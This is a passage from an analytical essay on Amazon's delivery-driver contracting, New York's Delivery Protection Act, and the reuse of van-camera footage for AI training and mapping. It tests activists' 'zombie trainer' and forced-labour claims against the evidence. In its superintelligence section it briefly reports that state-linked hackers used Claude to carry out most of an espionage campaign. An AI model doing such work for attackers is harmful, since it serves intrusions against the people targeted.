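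On 18 May the judge ruled that the settlement should be approved, noting that the general counsel's support was an important consideration under NLRB precedent. The judge was deciding whether to end the case, so the ruling doesn't show that Amazon would have won. Ten days later the union filed a motion to appeal to the NLRB's members in Washington, most of whom President Trump had appointed. Even a union victory would have left the homework claim unresolved, because the complaint concerned bargaining and retaliation rather than pay for training.

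### The recommendations and New York's bill

*Driven Down* makes five recommendations, which Wilkins summarises. The first is that Amazon should be directly accountable for its drivers, which is close to what the NLRB had argued in Palmdale. New York City's Delivery Protection Act would make companies accountable by requiring them to employ their delivery workers directly. The bill would require operators of last-mile warehouses, from which packages go out to customers, to hold a city licence and meet its conditions.

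*Testimony of Laura Padin* (2026) describes the main conditions on behalf of the National Employment Law Project, which supports the bill. The table compares these conditions with the five recommendations.

| *Driven Down* recommendation | What the bill would do, as supporters describe it |
| --- | --- |
| Make Amazon directly accountable for drivers | Require operators to employ nearly all their delivery workers directly |
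| Sharply curtail surveillance technology | Padin mentions no limit on cameras or scoring apps |
| Have people scrutinise or plan the routes | Make companies accountable for routes, but with no stated duty to have people check them |
| Let drivers report problem customers without penalty, and act on the reports | Ban retaliation against workers who use their rights under the law, but with no stated process for removing customers |
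| Have people oversee customer complaints | Give dismissed workers the records behind the decision, but with no stated review of each complaint |

The NYC Mayor's Office made the promise on routes in *Mayor Mamdani Backs “Delivery Protection Act” to Rein in Amazon’s Power* (2026), which says companies would also be accountable for quotas and schedules. The bill would carry out the first recommendation and parts of some others. Direct employment wouldn't by itself reduce surveillance. UPS employs its drivers and has tracked them for decades.

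The rule on dismissals might help drivers more than the table suggests. Except for egregious misconduct, operators would have to give 30 days' notice, state the reason and hand over all the records they relied on. Johnny, who lost his job after the seat-belt sensors failed, could have used those 30 days to show that the sensors were broken. The rule would do less for a driver who kept the job but lost shifts because of a low score.

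Ortiz (2026), who spoke for the city's worker protection agency in *Testimony of Carlos A. Ortiz*, said the bill would also let workers sue over violations. The agency supports the bill but has concerns about some provisions. Mandatory safety training would cover how to recognise heat stress. Williams had asked her manager for a poster on the same subject.

Drivers disagree about the bill. Gabrielly Sierra-Moreno told Wuthmann (2026, *NYC Council bill pits Amazon against Teamsters union*) that she knows her boss personally, has a flexible schedule and wouldn't want the DSP to shut down. José Huerta, a driver and Teamsters organiser, said that after an accident Amazon and the DSP "just blame each other". Julissa Alvarez, who owns Sierra-Moreno's DSP, pointed out that Amazon would not have to hire her employees. Current drivers therefore risk losing their jobs, even if the jobs that replaced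 theirs were better.

Amazon says the bill threatens more than 40 DSPs and over 5,000 jobs in the city, and that the company might move delivery operations elsewhere. In November 2026 it warned customers of extra fees of up to $5 an order. *‘They’re blowing this’* (Wuthmann, 2026) reports that a study partly funded by Amazon put the cost to customers at about $400 to $660 a year. Supporters deny that prices would have to rise. According to Supply Chain Dive, the same study predicted that companies would move much of their distribution to places such as New Jersey rather than absorb the cost. If they did, the city's licence rules might not apply to the warehouses where many drivers start their day.

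The council's first version of the bill, *NYC Council Introduction 1396* (2025), lapsed at the end of the session. Councilmember Tiffany Cabán introduced the current one, *NYC Council Introduction 518* (2026), on 12 February 2026. By mid-November it had 35 co-sponsors, well over a majority, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani had said he would sign it. The council had not voted by 20 November. Its speaker, Julie Menin, wanted changes to protect the bill from legal challenges, and Cabán's office expected a vote by the end of the year. Even if the council passed the bill by then, Amazon could probably keep using DSPs in the city until late 2028, because the bill allows two years to comply with the direct-employment rule.

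## Drivers' data and her wider argument about AI

Requiring companies to employ their drivers directly would settle who owes them wages, but not what happens to the video from their vans. In *Zombie Trainers and a New Era of Forced Labor*, Williams argues that drivers do a second, hidden job by supplying that video. She calls them "zombie trainers", people whose activity trains an AI system without their knowledge or pay. She also applies the term to prisoners, refugees and children who use educational apps, and DAIR's *The Exploited Labor Behind AI* uses it too. For drivers, her argument runs as follows:

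1. The van cameras film the road and the driver.
2. The footage improves the camera's own AI.
3. The footage may also help build high-definition 3D maps for self-driving vehicles.
4. Nobody tells the drivers this or pays them for it.
5. This is therefore forced labour by fraud.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### What the cameras keep

The cameras film both the road and the driver. According to Amazon's consent form, *Additional Acknowledgments and Authorizations for Background Check*, they run whenever the ignition is on and for up to 20 minutes after it is turned off.

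Most of the video never leaves the van, though. Netradyne's *Privacy policy* says that the device deletes over 99% of it within a few days and that the company keeps less than 0.1% as training data. For one lens recording a ten-hour shift, 0.1% would be 36 seconds. That share is an average across Netradyne's customers, and the share for Amazon's vans could be well above or below it. Small shares still add up, and Alexey Rybakov, a Netradyne vice-president, says in *How AI can support human drivers, …and become their friend!* that the company's AI models draw on about 25 billion miles of analysed driving.

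The claim that footage improves the camera is well supported, because Netradyne says the same. Its devices collect training data by default unless the law or a customer's contract prevents it. Netradyne is more likely to select a clip if a complaint or a random audit suggests that the camera made a mistake. A driver who reports a false infraction may therefore be doing something close to data labelling, which is marking examples for an AI system to learn from. Amazon's *Ground transportation privacy policy* (2023) also lists making alerts more accurate among its uses for drivers' data.

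Drivers may also train the routing software. Drivers told Eidelson that some of the managers who insisted on the exact route said following it would help the algorithm learn. Amazon said such accounts were false. If the drivers are right, this training takes time and effort, unlike being filmed. But they knew about it, so they don't quite fit Williams's definition of a zombie trainer.

### Maps for self-driving cars

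Williams and Miceli write only that Netradyne "is suspected" of using drivers' data to make the maps. *Zombie Trainers* is less guarded, saying that Hyundai can use delivery drivers' data without paying them.

Netradyne has advertised its mapping for years. Xconomy's *Startup Aims AI System for Safety, with Potential for Self-Driving* (2017) appeared 16 months after the company's founding. On 4 December 2018, Netradyne (2018) announced that Hyundai MNSOFT, the carmaker's navigation subsidiary, would use its camera data to develop maps for autonomous vehicles. The two companies had already spent nearly a year on a trial that mapped parts of the United States. *Hyundai CRADLE to leverage Netradyne dashcams and mapping data* (Symonds, 2019) reported that Hyundai's innovation arm then invested in Netradyne. *Meet Carmera, A Startup Using Delivery Fleets to Create 3D Maps* (Griffith, 2017) described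 another start-up that was using delivery vehicles for mapping.

So Netradyne did use customers' cameras to make maps, but it's unclear whether footage from Amazon's vans went into them. The dates don't support Williams, because the Hyundai partnership began more than two years before Amazon's rollout in February 2021. The partnership could have continued and used Amazon footage later, but the announcements can't show whether it did.

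Her figure of 500 million miles also predates the rollout. Williams and Miceli quote it alongside a total of one billion minutes of video, which Netradyne announced in January 2020, according to Automotive Fleet's *Netradyne Maps 1 Billion Miles, Captures 3 Billion Minutes of Video* (2020). Amazon's pilot began that April and covered just over two million miles, about 0.2% of the one billion miles Netradyne had reached by July.

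Williams and Miceli attribute the 500-million-mile statement to David Julian, whom they call Netradyne's chief executive. He was its chief technology officer, the title given in *Zombie Trainers* and in the trade magazine Work Truck. Williams also paraphrases him as saying that the company's goal of creating autonomous vehicle technology is quickly becoming a reality. In the 2018 announcement, Julian talks about updating maps with lane markings, signs and roadworks. This mapping is part of self-driving technology but would not by itself produce a self-driving vehicle.

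Amazon's 2023 policy supports part of the mapping claim. The cameras may upload footage when they detect something useful for improving "maps and routing", so the policy allows Amazon to use van video for at least its own maps. Suppliers may use drivers' personal information only to provide or improve services for Amazon and its DSPs, and Amazon says it doesn't sell the information.

These terms should stop Netradyne from giving Hyundai identifiable footage of drivers. They may not cover a map made from that footage, because the position of a stop sign isn't personal information. Netradyne says it may use de-identified data to develop products where its customers' contracts allow, but neither its policy nor Amazon's gives the terms of their contract. Amazon can also share camera data within its corporate group, which has included the self-driving car company Zoox since 2020, though this doesn't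 show that it has done so. The claim that Amazon drivers are helping to build maps for self-driving cars is plausible but unproven.

### What drivers agreed to

In March 2021 about 75,000 drivers had to sign the consent form or lose their jobs, according to Motherboard's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Forced to Sign ‘Biometric Consent’ Form or Lose Job* (2021). According to the form, the cameras are meant to improve the "safety and quality of the delivery experience" and protect drivers. The form lets Amazon, the DSP and technology providers collect the data. It doesn't mention AI training, 3D mapping or self-driving vehicles, so Williams is right about the wording.

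The form links to a separate privacy policy. By 2023, Amazon's policy disclosed that footage could improve maps and alerts. It also listed driver-assistance technology among the uses for camera data, but not self-driving vehicles. A driver would have learned about some of the reuse by reading the policy closely, but not by reading only the form.

Amazon's position is hard to reconcile with the later policy. Its spokesperson, Deborah Bass, told Motherboard not to believe critics "who claim these cameras are intended for anything other than safety". Better maps and routes may make deliveries safer, but they also help make them faster. Bass said accidents had fallen by 48% during the 2020 pilot, which supports the safety purpose, although Motherboard's report gives no comparison group.

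Rybakov describes Netradyne's training data as "collected with consent". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the demand that drivers sign the consent form or leave coercion. Even if signing under those conditions counts as consent to being filmed, it is weak evidence that drivers consented to a use the form doesn't mention.

Netradyne now lets drivers ask it to stop training its models on images of them, subject to applicable law. Images it has already selected can stay in the training data. In 2023, Williams and Miceli called for transparent information, a chance at fair compensation and the ability to opt in or out. Netradyne's opt-out partly meets those demands, but it only helps drivers who have heard of it and doesn't compensate anyone for their data.

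### Is it forced labour?

Williams writes that creating invisible jobs that benefit employers is "forced labor by way of fraud" and already illegal. She cites guidelines from the US Department of Homeland Security but doesn't quote a definition.

The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who hasn't offered to do it voluntarily. US import law, which Homeland Security helps enforce, uses almost the same words. The federal criminal statute covers labour obtained through force, threats of serious harm (including financial harm) or abuse of the legal process. The federal definition of labour trafficking includes fraud, but only when it is intended to subject the victim to servitude, debt bondage or slavery.

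On the known facts, the legal claim of forced labour fails, because Amazon's drivers applied for their jobs and can leave them. The threat of dismissal put real pressure on them to sign the form, but if losing an ordinary job were enough of a penalty, almost any condition of employment would amount to forced labour. Williams's best argument is about deception, since people can't volunteer for a task they don't know about. The International Labour Organization treats deception as a warning sign of forced labour. But some coercion must also keep the person working, and a driver who found out about the maps could quit.

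Privacy law looks more promising. In 2025 a federal judge approved a $4.25 million settlement with Lytx, another maker of AI vehicle cameras, according to Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025). Truck drivers had accused Lytx of scanning their faces without the notice and consent that Illinois requires, a claim that didn't require them to show that being filmed was a job.

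A simpler objection to the idea of a second job is that the DSP pays the driver for the shift, and the camera adds no time to it. Mentor homework takes up part of an evening, but a driver who passes a stop sign with the camera running does no extra work. A supermarket cashier's scanning also produces sales data that the shop can use or sell, and few people would say the cashier has two jobs.

Williams replies that companies otherwise pay people to collect this data. She writes that Hyundai admits the cost of hiring surveyors and equipping cars has held carmakers back, and that Hyundai partnered with Netradyne "to avoid paying wages". Symonds's article supports her point about equipment, saying that specialised mapping vehicles cost too much for many carmakers to run enough of them, but it doesn't mention wages. Netradyne's chief executive, Avneesh Agrawal, came closer to her point in 2020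 when he said that the company's data could replace "pricey surveys, specialized equipment, and human review". Some companies do organise filming as a separate activity. Uber uses cameras on third-party operators' vehicles to collect road footage for self-driving research.

This reply shows that the footage is valuable and that collecting it can be a job. But unlike a surveyor, who drives where the map needs updating, a delivery driver goes where the parcels need to go. The value of the data gives drivers a better argument for a share of the proceeds, like the royalties a musician earns when someone reuses a recording. Drivers could make that argument without using the label of forced labour, but they and the companies would still have to work out what a few seconds of video are worth.

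### Drivers, labellers and moderators

In their 2022 Noema essay, Williams, Miceli and Gebru had already placed drivers among the people who make AI possible. They treat delivery drivers, warehouse workers, data labellers and content moderators as one workforce. Their main historical example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures released in 2009. Its creators paid people small sums to label the pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do very short tasks. A system trained on ImageNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012, which helped make deep learning the dominant method in AI.

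The essay compares conditions across these jobs. Some exploited workers earn as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Facebook moderators employed by the outsourcing company Sama in Kenya had 50 seconds to judge a violent video, however long it was. Amazon's drivers have Mentor scores and tight routes. The essay also mentions start-ups that hire people to impersonate chatbots. Williams and Miceli's 2023 essay adds the example of workers in Madagascar who watched the feeds from supposedly smart cameras.

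These workers often work for a contractor rather than the company that benefits most, and software sets their pace. But the comparison has limits. If labellers stop work, the AI company loses the data it was buying, whereas a drivers' strike would hurt Amazon because parcels would be late, whatever happened to the cameras' training data. Drivers in the United States can also appeal to wage and union laws that may not protect a labeller in another country.

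In the essay, Williams and colleagues argue that AI ethics researchers should put worker organising at the centre of their field. Many had concentrated on removing bias from data and making models fair and transparent. Williams and colleagues think that if a company couldn't exploit workers, it would profit less from harmful systems and spread them more slowly. They also want highly paid technology workers to use their greater job security to help others. Their example is Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two Amazon designers who had helped organise climate protests. Amazon fired them in 2020, hours after a colleague invited corporate staff to hear warehouse workers talk about the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled.

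That case shows that Amazon was willing to punish this kind of alliance, but it gives less support to the economic argument. Higher pay for labellers would slow an AI company only if labelling were a large part of its costs or it couldn't find a substitute, and the essay includes no estimate of either. Organising also wouldn't necessarily stop a harmful product, since well-paid workers can build one too. It is more likely to improve the working conditions described in the essay, which is a good enough reason to support it.

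### Superintelligence as a distraction

The same essay describes superintelligent machines that make their own decisions as "far from reality" and a distraction from present harms. Many researchers would have agreed in 2022, but it isn't a reasonable description of AI in late 2026. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign with little human help. AI agents have become much more capable since then. These developments show that very capable autonomous systems are no longer a remote prospect, though they don't show that AI is sentient, an idea the essay also dismissed.

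Most of the labour argument holds whether or not superintelligence is close. A DSP that makes drivers do unpaid homework owes them for it either way. The claim that talk of superintelligence is a distraction holds up less well. If such systems may arrive soon, their risks are a serious problem in their own right, and people can worry about both those risks and drivers' wages.

Williams and colleagues warned that drivers supply data for self-driving cars that may one day replace them. Faster progress in AI makes that warning more urgent, but it could also undermine the essay's strategy by weakening the workers' bargaining position. Labellers will have less power to slow AI companies down if the systems need less human labelling, and drivers will have less power if Amazon can deliver without them.

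### Could any industry be next?

Williams and Miceli write at the end of their 2023 essay that "any industry could be next on the chopping block." They are discussing corporate greed, automation and exploitation in general, and don't specifically predict that Amazon's van cameras will spread to offices or hospitals. It is still an open question whether drivers are early subjects of methods that other workers will face later.

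Amazon is extending these methods. In October 2025 it presented smart glasses that would show drivers directions and delivery instructions, so they could use the glasses instead of their phones. According to Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), by the former DSP driver C. R. Calabria, the glasses switch on when the driver parks. Calabria cites a Reddit post reporting that some DSPs had begun training drivers to use them, which is thin evidence for a wide rollout. Amazon says the glasses will make deliveries safer and more seamless, and Calabria thinks this is very likely true. But they would also extend camera coverage from the van to the customer's door. If Amazon kept the video, it might be useful for training delivery robots, although Calabria doesn't report that Amazon plans this.

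Amazon also uses AI to monitor its warehouse workers. *Amazon is deploying AI to spy on its workers and bust unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) describes internal documents, which emerged from a dispute with the Canadian union Unifor, about a model called Atlas. Atlas combines hundreds of data points to measure unrest at each site and predict union organising. This evidence makes Williams's suspicion about Project Cheetah, the drivers' complaint form, more plausible than the interviews alone did, but it doesn't show that drivers' complaints go into Atlas or any similar model.

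Both examples come from Amazon, so they show the company expanding its own monitoring rather than other industries copying it. There is stronger evidence that AI cameras have spread across commercial driving. Lytx's cameras monitored truck drivers, and another group of truckers in Illinois is suing its employer over driver-facing cameras, according to Land Line's *Judge won’t toss truckers’ lawsuit over driver-facing cameras* (2025). Rybakov counts more than 250,000 Netradyne units in use.

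Other companies monitored drivers before Amazon did. UPS put GPS in its vehicles in 1991, and Netradyne had recorded more than 100 million minutes of driving before Amazon became a customer, Calabria writes. Netradyne's customers before the rollout included limousine services, utilities and freight companies. Calabria still thinks that other companies tend to follow Amazon, and links to a report of UPS installing surveillance cameras. UPS may have been copying Amazon, or both may have wanted fewer crashes and lower insurance costs. Internal documents naming Amazon as the reason would be better evidence of copying than the order of events.

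The contracting model may spread more easily than any particular device. David Weil, who ran wage and hour enforcement at the US Department of Labor under President Obama, told Eidelson that Amazon's apparent victory in the Palmdale case could encourage other companies to micromanage workers without taking on an employer's duties. He said it would become "more and more of a model" if companies could keep up the illusion. If Amazon is right that its contract standards are already common in delivery, much of what Weil fears has already happened there. No judge decided whether Amazon was a joint employer, so the Palmdale settlement doesn't make the arrangement lawful elsewhere. But a company deciding whether to hire drivers or use contractors may care less about the legal question than that Amazon has not, so far, had to bargain with any of the drivers.
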